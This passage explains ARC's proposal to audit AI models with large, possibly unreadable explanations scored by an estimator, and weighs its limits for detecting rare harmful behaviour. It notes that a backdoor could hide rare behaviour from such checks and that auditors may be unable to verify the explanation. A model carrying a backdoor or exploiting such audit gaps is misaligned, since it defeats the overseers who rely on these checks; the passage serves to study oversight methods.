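The strongest argument for trusting very high scores depends on people being able to understand the explanation. ARC drops this requirement. It expects a full explanation of a large network to be as large as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would take this explanation as input and return a number, such as the probability of a catastrophe.

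ARC sees this as an advantage because it doesn't expect people to be able to understand all of a large network's structure. An unreadable explanation could also be tested. If it predicted many ordinary behaviours as accurately as sampling did, that would be some evidence for its predictions about behaviours too rare to sample. The evidence would be weaker if rare behaviours depended on structure that had no effect on ordinary ones, as with a backdoor.

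However, an auditor would lose the chance to read an explanation and notice a problem they weren't looking for, such as the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's answers in Russian. An estimator covers only the quantities someone chooses to estimate. If the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, the developers can retrain the model, but they could not tell from the number alone what the model was trying to do.

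The auditor might also have no way to check the explanation. ARC relies on the procedure that produces the explanation during training, which should be accurate on average over many training runs, and doesn't require its estimator to verify the result. ARC hopes that this procedure would take no longer than training itself. But an outside auditor who received only the finished model and an unreadable explanation would have to trust that the developer had followed the procedure. To avoid this, the auditor would need to observe the training run or repeat it.
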